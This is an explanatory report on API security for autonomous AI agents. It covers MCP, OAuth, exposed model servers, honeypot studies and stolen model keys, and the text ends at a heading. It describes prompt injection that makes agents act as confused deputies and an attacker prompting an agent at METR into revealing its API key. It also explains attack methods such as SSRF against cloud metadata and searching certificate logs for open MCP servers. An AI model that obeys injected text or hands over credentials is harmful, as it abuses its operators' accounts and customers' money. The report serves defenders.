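# API security for autonomous AI and machine-learning systems

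## Which interfaces an autonomous AI system uses, and how access to them works

An application programming interface (API) lets one program request data or an action from another. For example, a weather app gets its forecast through an API, and an online shop uses one to charge a card. API security means making sure that each caller has the right to make its request and that the reply reveals no more than it should.

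Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models through an API. A customer's program sends text over the internet, and the customer pays for the reply. An AI agent is a model run in a loop that chooses and makes API calls to carry out a task. It also uses other organisations' APIs, for example to search a mailbox, change a database record or move money. An attacker with access to a customer's model API account can run up the customer's bill, while access to the agent's other APIs can let the attacker act in the customer's name.

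### A request and a response

Most web APIs use HTTP, the protocol browsers use. The caller sends a request to an endpoint, a network address where the API accepts requests. The request has a method (GET to read something, POST to create something), headers that hold data such as the caller's credential, and often a body with the details. The service returns a three-digit status code and usually data in JSON, a plain-text format of names and values.

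Stripe's *Create a refund*, a page from the payments company's developer documentation, shows a typical case. The caller names the charge to reverse and may give an amount in the smallest unit of the currency. The sample response contains an identifier for the refund, the amount (1000, which is ten dollars) and the status "succeeded". This single call is enough to issue the refund if the credential is valid and the charge has not already been fully refunded. The refund cannot exceed what remains of the original charge, and the money can only go back to the card that paid.

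### One turn of an agent's loop

A language model produces text. It cannot send an HTTP request. "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for the company's Claude models. Ordinary software around the model does the acting, and one turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The software sends the model the user's message and a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in plain language and a schema, which sets out the arguments it takes.
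2. The model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in the arguments.
3. The software executes the tool call, usually by calling an API with a credential that the software holds.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model.
5. The cycle repeats from step 2 until the model answers without a tool call.

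*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) reproduces messages from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In one, the model calls a command to read a file. Codex runs it and puts the file's contents in the next request as a string of text, directly after the model's call. A single turn may include hundreds of calls. Codex resends the whole history with each request, so a sentence that a tool returned early on is still in the model's input many steps later, unless Codex has condensed the conversation to save space.

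Step 3 is the natural place for a security check because that is where a proposal becomes an action. The credential can also stay there, since the model needs to name the refund tool but doesn't need to see the payments key. However, Anthropic runs its web search and code execution tools on its own servers, and the developer's application usually sees those calls only after they have finished. A developer who wants to vet each call beforehand has to do without those tools or build an equivalent.

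### Four interfaces, and a refund agent that uses them

An online shop might put an agent in charge of refunds. The agent reads customers' support emails, looks up their orders in the shop's database and issues refunds through a payments API. When a customer writes that a ten-dollar mug arrived broken, the agent's model calls a tool that searches the orders and gets the record back as text. It then calls the refund tool with the charge's identifier, and the customer gets the money without anyone at the shop reading the email.

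The shop's software calls the model through the model's API. Each step of the loop sends the provider a new request with a credential in the header, and the provider bills the shop for each request. Customers never call this API directly, but the shop's software sends their words through it.

The mailbox, the database and the payments service each have a tool API, through which the agent's decisions take effect. Developers are producing such tools quickly. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public repositories alone between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions.

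Staff manage an agent through dashboards and administrative endpoints, where they create keys, edit the agent's instructions, read its logs and restart its servers. Stripe's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* describes one such interface, where an administrator can turn agent access on or off for a whole team and revoke a colleague's connected AI applications one at a time or all at once. An intruder with an administrator's powers over such a system can issue a new key, and so doesn't need to trick the agent or steal its existing key.

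Agents connect to each other once the shop divides the work among them. The refund agent might send the order search to a second agent, or query a delivery company's agent to check whether the parcel arrived. Surapani and colleagues warn that each additional agent can bring its own hidden prompt, memory and credentials. The model receives the other agent's answer as text, just as it receives a customer's email.

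### Authentication, authorisation and the credentials that carry them

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that caller may do what the request asks. An HTTP service returns status code 401 when the credential is missing or invalid, and 403 when the credential is valid but does not permit the action. People often confuse authentication with authorisation, partly because code 401 is officially named "Unauthorized". The difference matters more for agents than for most software because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a service can verify which agent sent a request and still be unable to determine whether that agent may take this action for this person.

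The simplest credential is an API key, a long-lived secret string that grants access to whoever presents it. The amount of access varies widely. Stripe's *API keys* lists a publishable key, which a shop can safely put in its web pages because it cannot create charges or read account data, and other keys that must stay secret. Anyone who has the full secret key can do anything in the account, including issuing refunds, according to Stripe's *Restricted API keys*. A restricted key limits the damage from a leak because it has only the permissions its owner picked.

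An access token is a credential that a service issues for a limited time and a limited set of permissions, called its scope. A stolen token stops working when it expires, whereas a stolen key works until somebody notices and revokes it. Tokens require extra infrastructure to issue and renew them.

OAuth is a standard that lets a user authorize one program to act for them at another service without sharing a password. To connect the support mailbox, the shop's owner goes to the mail provider's page, reviews the permissions the refund agent requests, and agrees. The provider then issues an access token to the agent's software. The owner can later withdraw the agent's access without changing the mailbox password. This process suits a person at a screen better than a program that runs unattended. Stripe, for example, ends an OAuth session 14 days after the user approves it, and the user must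 then approve it again. Stripe offers an agent API key for autonomous programs that cannot use OAuth, so the least supervised software may end up with the longer-lived credential. Stripe does limit the key's permissions. It gave customers until 30 November 2026 to replace full-access keys on its agent connection and was to start refusing those keys in December.

### The Model Context Protocol

Before late 2024, a developer who wanted a model to use five services often wrote five separate connectors, and wrote them again for the next AI application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, replaces these with one message format. It has three roles, which Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* illustrates with the code editor Visual Studio Code. The editor is the host, the AI application that the person uses. For each outside service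 the host creates a client, a component that keeps up the connection to that one service. At the other end is an MCP server, a program that offers tools or data to agents. The client asks the server for its list of tools, the host shows that list to the model, and when the model picks a tool the client passes on the call. A refund call, without its bookkeeping fields, might look like this:

```json
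{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_refund",
    "arguments": { "charge": "ch_1042", "amount": 1000 }
  }
}
```

A Model Context Protocol (MCP) server can be local or remote. A local server is a process on the user's own machine, such as one that opens files there, and it typically serves a single client. A remote server runs on its owner's machines and serves many clients over HTTP. The protocol is designed so that the host keeps the full conversation and gives each server only the information it needs. A weather server, for example, should not be able to read the user's email. This separation is incomplete, because the host combines the tools of all its servers into one list for a single model, which receives all their results.

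Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), from the July 2026 version of the specification, makes authorisation optional. Remote servers that implement it should use OAuth. If a client with permission only to read files tries to write one, the server should respond with a 403 error and name the missing scope. Local servers instead take their credentials from the environment, the settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. A defender therefore can't assume that a given MCP server checks its callers.

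### What changes when the caller is an agent

In a conventional refund program, a programmer writes every call in advance, so a reviewer can read the code and list every call it can make to the payments API. The refund agent's calls can't be listed this way because the model chooses them at run time, and only the credentials and the surrounding software firmly limit them. Nordic APIs' *Top API Authorization Risks With AI Agents* observes that because nobody knows which route the agent will take, developers grant it too many permissions to cover many possible routes, and it collects more over time.

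The agent also reads text written by strangers, such as emails, and may follow instructions in it, whereas an ordinary program would only store or forward it. Surapani and colleagues use the inbox as their example of an endpoint that both needs protection and is a source of hostile instructions. Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it to make the model follow an attacker's instructions. When it works, the agent becomes a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its legitimate access for someone who lacks it. The payments company would see nothing odd about the resulting request, because it comes from the right software with a valid key.

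Finally, the agent acts without a person watching. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call, and the protocol leaves the design of any approval screen to the application. On its MCP server, Stripe marks creating a refund as an action for human confirmation. Yet Stripe's *API keys* also gives refunds as an example of work for an autonomous agent, and Stripe automatically applies approval rules to agent keys. These two positions are only narrowly compatible, because a shop that confirms every ten-dollar refund by hand saves little work, while one that confirms none lets a program that the public can influence issue refunds unchecked. Most shops would presumably want a person involved above some amount, and choosing that amount is as much a business decision as a technical one.

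### What the refund agent holds, and who might want it

The refund agent needs four credentials to do its job, and the staff who look after it hold a fifth kind.

| Credential | What it opens | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| API key for the model provider | The model's own API | Run models at the shop's expense |
| OAuth access token for the support mailbox | Reading and sending mail | Read customers' letters and write to them as the shop |
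| Database user name and password | Order records | Copy names and addresses, or alter orders if the account can write |
| Restricted key for the payments API | Refunds | Refund past purchases |
| Staff logins to the management interfaces | Keys, instructions, logs | Create new credentials or rewrite the agent's instructions |

Customers, and anyone else with an email address, can attack the agent with the least effort because it reads whatever arrives. A dishonest customer can try to get a refund for a mug that arrived intact. A stranger gains less from this because the money returns to the original card. This protection depends on the payments key having narrow permissions. Stripe's MCP server also offers a tool that sends money to an outside recipient, and a stranger would have more reason to attack an agent with access to it.

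Other attackers never write to the agent. Some scan the internet for databases and dashboards that the owner left open. Some look for keys in published code or on an employee's infected laptop. A supplier is also a risk, because whoever runs an MCP server that the shop has installed, or has broken into that supplier, sees the calls the server receives and writes the text it returns. An employee with a dashboard login can attack without breaking in. Others, such as a competitor or a curious outsider, may send the agent many messages and study the answers to learn its instructions or imitate the model behind it.

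Security teams have catalogues of the weaknesses that such people exploit. The best known are the top-ten lists published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit community. Its API list first appeared on 31 December 2019, and the current edition dates from June 2023, according to the *OWASP API Security Top 10 Project* page. ISACA's *Reviewing the 2023 OWASP API Top 10* attributes the creation of a separate API list to the growing adoption of APIs. The current list for agents is the 2026 edition, which OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) announced on 9 December 2025. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners worked on it, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. A third list, easily confused with the agent list, covers applications built on language models in general. OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026)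 released a new edition of this third list in September 2026, together with a separate Agent Control Standard for securing agents. A defender of the refund agent needs the API list as much as the agent list, even though the API list is older than MCP, because every refund the model proposes reaches the payments company as an ordinary API request.

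## Internal services left open to the internet

The refund agent depends on programs that the shop's customers never see. If the shop runs its own model instead of paying a provider, a model server such as Ollama loads the model and generates text on request. A compute scheduler such as Ray divides large calculations among many machines. A vector database stores documents so that software can search them by meaning, and a workflow builder such as n8n or Flowise connects the model to the mailbox and the order records. Staff monitor these programs through dashboards. Each program has an API that its designers mostly expected only people inside the company to call.

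### Why these services become public

A newly installed Ollama server accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren*. Its API has no login, which is harmless while one person uses one machine. But if a developer opens Ollama to the network so that a colleague or a second computer can use the model, anyone who finds the address can list, run and copy the models or add new ones.

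Many other AI tools come without a login. *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*, a study by the cloud security company Wiz, names the workflow builders Flowise and Langflow, the vector databases ChromaDB and Milvus, and the notebook program Marimo. A scheduler without a login is especially dangerous because its job is to run code that callers submit.

*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) gives a historical reason why MCP servers are left open. Developers first ran them mainly as local processes, where the operating system controls who can access them. Support for HTTP came later, and the development kits do not enforce authentication by default. Hosting platforms such as Vercel, Railway and Hugging Face Spaces then give a project a public hostname without requiring a login. The hostname is rarely secret, because a website needs a certificate to encrypt its traffic, and certificate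 authorities record the certificates they issue in public logs. Anyone can search those logs for names containing "mcp", as Padilla did.

With AI coding assistants, a developer can now build and publish a tool in an afternoon, often with permissive settings, and the employer may not know that it exists. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw* (Hinton, 2026) attributes this account to Censys, a company that scans the public internet.

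Some services have a login that doesn't work. A login check "fails open" if an error lets the caller in instead of leading to refusal. Wiz found such a check in LiteLLM, a popular AI gateway that forwards requests to several model providers and stores the keys for them. When LiteLLM could not validate a caller's token, it continued with an empty user record that had no restrictions, so any string, even a single character, gave full access to the gateway's MCP functions. An owner who tested the gateway only with a correct token would not have noticed the problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, lost an API key in March 2026 after a similar error in a researcher's dashboard.

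### What a stranger can do with an open endpoint

The easiest gain for attackers is free use of somebody else's model and hardware. Researchers study who seeks this access by setting up decoy servers, called honeypots, and recording the traffic. Lenhard (2026), in *What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network*, describes 14 decoys that imitated LiteLLM, Ollama and vLLM. The first malicious request arrived within five hours. Over four weeks from late October 2026, the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 internet addresses.

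| What the requests did | Share of requests | Addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Listed models, checked versions or server health | 76.5% | 9,853 |
| Looked for secrets and configuration files | 7.5% | 1,362 |
| Tried exploits and proxy tricks meant for other software | 6.4% | 1,427 |
| Used the model without permission | 5.8% | 630 |
| Tried to override the model's rules or extract its instructions | 1.8% | 32 |
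| Looked for MCP servers and other agent tools | 1.4% | 2,161 |
| Tampered with models or administrative functions | 0.7% | 342 |

Most callers only checked what was available on the server. Many of those who did use a model tested which one was really answering. One test was a riddle about sheep, with numbers that changed each time so that a canned reply would fail. One client sent the same multiplication 6,408 times. Such checks make sense for someone who plans to use the server later or pass it on.

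Someone who finds an exposed model server can offer it to other people, putting them at risk too. OffSeq's *The Coding-Agent Trap* summarises a case in which somebody found a researcher's decoy and offered it to others as a free model. A real coding agent connected and sent the decoy its session history, working directories, output from the user's file system and a list of its tools. The decoy triggered no tool calls, but a malicious operator could have, because an agent acts on the model's replies. Lenhard also recorded attempts to replace the model on a decoy with another. An attacker who did this on the refund agent's model server could write the agent's tool calls.

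An open server may also expose what it stores. An n8n server stores the credentials for every system it connects, so Hinton's warning applies as much to the shop's mailbox and database as to n8n itself. In about 40 requests to Lenhard's decoys, the senders tried to create a "model" from a system file, such as the one where Linux keeps its users' password data. In October 2026, the French security company Sekoia described how one intruder stole credentials from a decoy Flowise server it ran, then tried to turn the server's AI agent into an assistant for attacking other targets.

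Attackers gain more if they can run commands on the machine itself. Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Flowise, LangChain, Langflow, ChromaDB, Ollama and other services for 90 days. LiteLLM lets an administrator test the settings for an MCP server before saving them, and a vulnerable version ran whatever command those settings contained. Attackers submitted settings that installed a cryptocurrency miner. Their program then returned a valid MCP greeting, so the test appeared to succeed.

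Attackers used prompt injection instead on decoys of agent-building software. They sent text that apparently told the agent to run a command that contacted an address they controlled. This let them confirm that the injection had worked without seeing the agent's reply. Wiz did not capture the prompts, so it reconstructed them from the programs the decoys started.

Once inside, some attackers knew the products well. They read LiteLLM's master key from the running program's memory because it was not in a file on the disk. One hid a cryptominer in a folder with the same name as the settings folder for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Wiz doesn't say how many attacks of each kind it saw, so the study is better evidence of what attackers can do than of how often they do it. In *When AI infrastructure becomes the target*, Gund and Maniath (2026) report credential theft and cryptomining in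 attacks Microsoft examined on exposed AI services, including LiteLLM gateways. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be limited to Wiz's decoys.

### Reaching services further inside

A public server can also expose private machines through server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an attacker makes the server fetch an address that the attacker cannot reach directly. Suppose the shop's MCP server has a tool that fetches web pages for the agent, and a stranger calls it with the address of an internal administration page. The request comes from inside the shop's network, so the firewall allows it, and the tool may return the page to the stranger.

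Cloud machines can reach a metadata service at an internal address. Programs on the machine use it to get their settings and, often, temporary credentials for the owner's cloud account. A web-fetching tool that accepts any address may fetch those credentials too.

Padilla found such a tool in a document-processing MCP server called epwforge. A request for the metadata service took 11.9 seconds, against 0.3 seconds for a comparison address, so Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service. Padilla did not retrieve anything from it for ethical reasons, so the timing is indirect evidence that credentials were accessible. The developer fixed the tool by limiting it to a list of approved sites.

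Attackers try this on model servers as well. Three senders used the model-download function on Lenhard's decoys to try to scan the internal network behind them. Enterprise Security Tech's *Attackers Are Quietly Mapping the AI Stack* reports more than 91,000 attack sessions on an Ollama decoy between October 2025 and January 2026, in two campaigns. One campaign tried to make the server open outbound connections. GreyNoise, the company behind the data, thought this might be the work of researchers seeking bug bounties, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Deployments Targeted in 91,000+ Attack Sessions*. The other campaign searched for misconfigured gateways, and two addresses produced its 80,469 sessions over eleven days.

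### How many servers are exposed

In the broadest recent count, reported by Hinton, Censys found AI-related software open to the internet on 164,088 servers in October 2025 and on 267,915 in July 2026, a rise of 63%. The workflow builder n8n accounted for 113,926 of them, more than twice as many as the next product, OpenClaw, an agent that people run as a personal assistant.

Counts of exposed Ollama servers differ widely. A joint study by SentinelOne and Censys, described in SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, found 175,000, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. Cornelißen reports that a scan by the security firm Rapid7 on 10 November 2026 found 7,675. The scans probably covered different places and applied different tests, since it is hard to believe that more than nine in ten owners closed their servers between the two. An earlier Censys count, described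 in its *Ollama Drama*, identified 10,600 instances with high confidence, and more than a quarter of them did not use Ollama's default port (the numbered channel where scanners would look first).

Even repeating the same search is an unreliable way to measure growth. In September 2025, Cisco Talos found 1,139 Ollama servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. The same query returned more than 25,000 in April 2026, according to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* in the newsletter insecurestack. The newsletter attributes some, but not all, of the rise to Shodan's improved ability to recognise Ollama.

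SC Media adds that 48% of the 175,000 Ollama servers supported tool calling and treats this as a sign of greater danger. The sign is weaker than it sounds because other software executes the tool calls, so a stranger who reaches one of these servers can't necessarily run commands on it.

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted 21,639 exposed OpenClaw instances on 31 January 2026. Two months later, Censys data showed 63,070, about half of them on the servers of three Chinese cloud companies, according to longform.social. Hinton's comparison with n8n implies fewer than 57,000 in July. Counts of exposed MCP servers also vary. Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026) repeats a Censys figure from May 2026, while Padilla's own search of Censys data that month returned about 21,000. Together, these counts suggest that tens of thousands of servers are open for several of these products.

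### Padilla's tests of public MCP servers

Finding a server reveals little about what a stranger can do with it. In July 2026, Padilla, an independent researcher, went further and tested how public MCP servers behave. Padilla searched eleven sources for candidates: certificate logs, the code-sharing sites GitHub and Hugging Face, the package registries npm and PyPI, three directories of MCP servers, and the scanning services Censys, FOFA and Shodan. Padilla's software sent each candidate the message that opens an MCP session and kept the ones that answered correctly.

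Four runs between 15 and 24 July confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, or 640 after removing duplicates. A second program then examined 414 of them with up to 34 test modules. Of these modules, 13 analysed only what a server declares about itself, and 21 interacted with the server. Padilla left out the tests that try to overload a server. Automated results pointed to command injection (input that the server runs as a command) on 38 servers, SSRF on 29 and leaked tokens on 18.

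Padilla checked the strongest findings by hand and reported 68 vulnerabilities to the servers' maintainers. When the paper appeared, 19 were public and 49 were still under a 90-day embargo. One of the public vulnerabilities was in a document search tool that inserted the caller's text directly into a database query. A specially written search returned far more data than a normal one, and the maintainer released a patch. The 68 checked vulnerabilities are stronger evidence than the automated counts, because Padilla has not yet measured how often the software raises false alarms.

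The study's best-known figure is that 380 of the 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, but some of those servers used API keys or fixed tokens instead. Padilla found that these tokens were often empty or easy to guess. In the 21 July run, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let callers use tools without a credential. Zhou and colleagues (2026) found no authentication on 40.55% of servers in a larger sample.

Padilla's way of selecting servers also pushes the OAuth figure up. The search excluded any server that responded to the opening message by requiring a login. If the shop had protected its own MCP server properly, Padilla would probably never have tested it. The 91.8% therefore covers only servers that would start a session without a login. It also leaves out local servers and the 226 confirmed servers that refused the tests, gave malformed answers or had gone offline. Servers on private networks are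 missing too, and they may be the majority. A Wiz report reproduced by ccinfo.nl found MCP servers in at least 80% of cloud environments, with 5% facing the internet.

Together, the 640 servers offered 687 tools for running shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, without asking for a credential. Padilla identified these tools from their names, descriptions and parameters, and sent only harmless test commands. The number of servers offering such tools is probably in the dozens, because Padilla elsewhere equates servers that allow shell commands without a login with those rated critical, and the largest run found 41 of those. Padilla's conclusion refers to hundreds of exposed servers, but that figure counts tools, and one server can offer many.

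Of the 464 servers in that run, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. Padilla attributes the turnover to preview versions, automated tests, restarts and developers' laptops going offline. A missed connection in one scan doesn't prove the owner took a server down permanently. But the turnover makes vulnerabilities hard to report, because a server may be gone before the warning arrives and the same code may reappear at a new address. Servers rated critical were more likely to stay online; only 9 of the 41 had disappeared.

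### Reachable servers and harmful ones

Some servers are open to the public on purpose, such as an MCP server that demonstrates a unit converter or searches public documents. Scans may also count decoys like Lenhard's, which are deliberately made to look insecure. According to Hinton, Censys warns that exposure does not prove that a system is vulnerable or compromised.

A service that can be reached from the internet may still require a login. Most of the OpenClaw instances that Censys found in January required a token to view or use them. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) cites a different count of 42,665 exposed instances, 93.4% of which had conditions that would let someone bypass the login. Both claims could be true, since a flawed login looks the same from outside as a sound one.

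Scanners can look for signs of weakness without breaking in. Censys read the version number on 89% of the exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The typical server was about four months behind. A version number is only indirect evidence of weakness, because the owner may have put other protections in front of the server. However, 67% of the n8n servers exposed the program's port directly.

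Rapid7's scan came closer to measuring actual intrusion by checking the model lists of the 7,675 open Ollama servers for entries the owners were unlikely to have made. It found signs of outside access on 4,209 servers (54.8%). On 3,091 servers the list contained marker names, some of which included the server's own address, and 1,817 had models loaded from a bare numerical address. A marker suggests that a stranger was able to write to the server, but it doesn't show whether the stranger was a criminal or a researcher, or whether anything was stolen.

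A May 2026 incident at METR shows how easily an exposed service can lead to harm. METR publishes records of what AI agents did during its tests through a viewer on its website. The viewer mistakenly exposed a way to send read-only queries to its database. The queries covered only public data by default, but a bug could let a caller reach unpublished results. This was more serious because the database, which was supposed to hold only results from non-sensitive models, also contained some sensitive model data by mistake.

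At the time, attackers were using AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. They tried the query endpoint in passing. METR shut down nearly all its public services after a tip-off about the attack and restored the endpoint a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it to METR, which took the endpoint offline and paid a reward. METR found no sign that the attackers had discovered the bug or read any unpublished data.

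METR now runs its public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a configuration error in one should not expose the other. It has also expanded its logging of database queries. A shop could use the same separation for the refund agent by giving any public order-tracking page its own copy of the few fields it displays, with no connection to the full customer database.

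## Stolen keys to AI models

A model provider runs its model for anyone who presents a valid API key and charges the account that owns the key. If someone steals a customer's key, the thief's requests look much like the customer's own. They may come from an unfamiliar address or in unusual numbers, but by the time anyone notices, the provider has already run them and charged the customer.

In LLMjacking, attackers use stolen credentials to run large language models (LLMs) at the victim's expense. The security company Sysdig reported it in May 2024. The first attackers it saw used whichever models were already enabled on the victim's account. By September, attackers were trying to enable others, and the potential cost to a victim had nearly tripled to more than $100,000 a day, according to Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024).

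Real bills have since reached that level. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes cases of fraudulent charges passing $100,000 in a single day, and some organisations had run up $1 million before anyone cut off access. These cases come from Google's incident responders, whom companies tend to call when something has gone badly wrong, so the usual loss is presumably smaller.

### How keys get out

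A key has to be stored somewhere that the program using it can read. Many developers start by typing the key into the program or a settings file beside it, and if they later publish the code, they publish the key too.

Deleting a published file does not protect a key that someone has already copied. In May 2026 the company behind the AI gateway LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool for running agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that an attacker used the key in October. The tool held an access token that controlled all of LiteLLM's code repositories. The attacker took the token and released a version of LiteLLM containing malware that steals credentials.

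The poisoned version stayed on PyPI, the registry from which Python developers install packages, for about two hours. Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, because automated systems often download the same package repeatedly, and no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach from it when Martin wrote. Microsoft found that the malware ran whenever Python started on an infected machine, even for a program that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was trying stolen logins for Amazon's cloud service, AWS, to see which AI models they could access.

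Anyone can steal a key from a website's browser code without breaking in, because the website sends that code to every visitor. A developer who calls a model directly from a web page therefore makes the key public. *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), a developer's post on Google's forum, describes one such case. (Gemini is Google's family of models, and Vite is a tool that packages code for browsers.) The project was a small prototype that had been idle since November 2025, but its key still worked. On 28 April 2026 somebody used it to run up about $6,000 in charges in roughly 40 minutes, and Google's automated systems suspended the project soon afterwards.

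The usual advice is to keep keys out of the code and in environment variables, which the operating system hands to the program. Google recommends this for Gemini keys in its documentation, which Tech Dev Notes (2026) reproduces. This prevents the most common accident, but the key still has to be stored somewhere. On a Mac, Google tells users to put it in a plain text file that the system reads when they open a terminal. On a web server, it is often in a file called ".env", which a badly configured server will send to anyone who requests it. Lenhard's decoys received such requests from strangers.

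An AI agent can leak a key in a way that older software could not. If the key is stored on the machine where the agent runs, and the agent has a tool for reading files or settings there, a stranger who can talk to the agent may get the key by asking for it.

### METR's March 2026 theft

This happened to METR, the evaluation non-profit. One of its researchers was running agents on a personal server rented from Amazon, which the researcher had deliberately made reachable from the internet behind a Google login. An AI had written the server's app from the researcher's descriptions, a practice known as "vibe coding", and an error in the app silently switched off the login. For several days anyone could use the system, which also held an API key for METR's general account with a model developer.

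METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching lists of newly registered websites, such as the public certificate logs, for names that suggested language models or agents. The attacker then got one of the agents to reveal its API key by prompting it, and added their own login credential to the server so they could return.

Over the next three weeks, the attacker used the key to run publicly available models, which would have cost about $600,000 at normal prices. METR lost no money, because the developer had given it free credits, but this also meant that it received no large invoice to alert it to the theft. The theft was also hard to notice because METR's own experiments use a lot of computing.

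Once METR realised that the extra usage was not part of an evaluation, it traced the theft to the researcher's server. It suspended all of the researcher's access, replaced every credential on the server, preserved a copy of the machine for investigation and wiped the researcher's laptop. Repairing the login alone would have left the attacker with a working key. METR and an outside security firm, Calif, found no compromise beyond that one key.

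The stolen key gave access only to models that any paying customer could use. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, but this researcher had no access to those. METR has since tightened its rules on putting its credentials on machines it does not own, and it now requires a security review before researchers put an application on the public internet. If software outside the agent's reach had held the key, the agent could not have given it away.

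### Google keys that became secret after publication

Unlike the developers in these cases, who exposed something they should have kept private, thousands of Google's customers published their keys because Google told them to. For more than a decade Google said that the API keys for services such as Maps were not secrets, and its Maps instructions had developers paste the key into the web page. Google used the key to identify which project to bill and never meant it to prove who was calling.

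Gemini changed that, as Leon shows in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules*. Leon works for Truffle Security, a company that searches for leaked credentials. The problem arose in three steps:

1. A developer created a key for a map and put it on a public website.
2. Months or years later, a colleague switched on the Gemini API in the same Google Cloud project.
3. The map key now worked for Gemini too. Google sent no warning and asked for no confirmation.

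New keys had a similar problem because they worked for every API enabled in the project unless the developer restricted them. Anyone who copied such a key from the website could run Gemini at the owner's expense, use up the owner's quota so that the owner's software stopped working, and read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini, which for the refund shop might include customers' letters.

To find out how common this was, Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a roughly 700-tebibyte archive of public web pages. It found 2,863 live keys that gave access to Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google itself. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed, and when Leon's team tried it, Google's server returned a list of models. The search did not measure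 how many of the keys thieves had used, and it missed keys on pages that Common Crawl did not copy.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Four days later Google replied that the behaviour was intended. After the researchers sent examples from Google's own websites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and then began blocking the exposed keys from Gemini. Truffle Security published its findings on 26 February 2026, and Google updated its security checklist for Firebase, its service for building apps, the same day. According to PPC Land's *Google API keys hiding in plain sight now unlock Gemini AI* (2026), Google still told developers in the updated checklist that Firebase keys were not secret.

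The best-known bill from this period went to a small development company in Mexico that normally spent about $180 a month on Google's AI. On 11 and 12 February 2026, somebody used the company's stolen key to generate text and images with Gemini 3 Pro, running up a bill of $82,314.44. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) reports that Google's representative responded that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials.

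heise online's *Google's unprotected API keys a security and cost risk* presents this bill as an example of the problem Leon found, and Truffle Security has also cited it. The link is unproven. The developers did not know how their key had leaked, and some people who discussed the case online suspected a public code repository. What the bill does establish is how much a thief can spend with one Gemini key in two days.

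A less famous complaint fits Leon's account better. In *Stuck for 60 days with $19,000 bill due to Gemini privilege escalation* (2026), a customer on Google's forum blames the bill on a key created for Maps on 30 November 2018, years before Gemini launched. This is the customer's own version, written during a billing dispute, but Google could easily check the key's age.

The Gemini API stopped accepting unrestricted keys on 19 June, according to Google (2026), so an unrestricted key left in the code for an old web map can no longer be used to run up Gemini charges. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) reports that Google also planned to refuse all keys of the old type from September. The replacement, called an auth key, belongs to a specific service account, an identity that Google gives to a program. Auth keys work only with Gemini by default,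 and Google says it can quickly block any that its systems find in public. A stolen auth key still works until Google or its owner blocks it.

### Companies that hold many customers' keys

The refund shop may give copies of its model key to several other companies. An AI gateway needs the key to forward requests. A hosting platform, which runs the shop's software, stores it among the environment variables. An evaluation platform needs a key to call a model that grades the agent's answers, for example on whether they followed the shop's refund policy. None of these companies can store only a hash of the key, as a website does with passwords, because the provider requires the real key. An intruder at one of them may therefore collect the keys of many customers.

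Braintrust, an evaluation platform, discovered in May 2026 that someone had broken into an AWS account where it kept customers' model keys. It had confirmed only one affected customer but urged every customer to revoke and replace their keys, according to Secure Blink's *Braintrust confirms AWS cloud breach* (2026). After such a breach, a company can rarely be sure which keys the intruder copied, so all its customers have to replace theirs.

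A break-in at Comet, which runs the evaluation platform Opik, shows that an intruder may be able to steal a key without permission to view it. Between 24 and 26 October 2026, somebody used the credential of an inactive user account to enter a few of Comet's internal test workspaces. Although the account had no administrator rights, the intruder obtained 29 of Comet's own keys for OpenAI and Anthropic, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing*. Comet says that nobody accessed its customers' keys.

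Opik hides a key on the screen once the user has saved it, but continues to use it in the background. Comet has not explained exactly how the intruder got the keys out, but its fix strongly suggests one method. Opik now requires the user to re-enter the key whenever someone changes the provider's web address. Before the fix, anyone who could edit the address could probably have obtained the saved key by making Opik send it to their own server.

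### The October 2026 breaches

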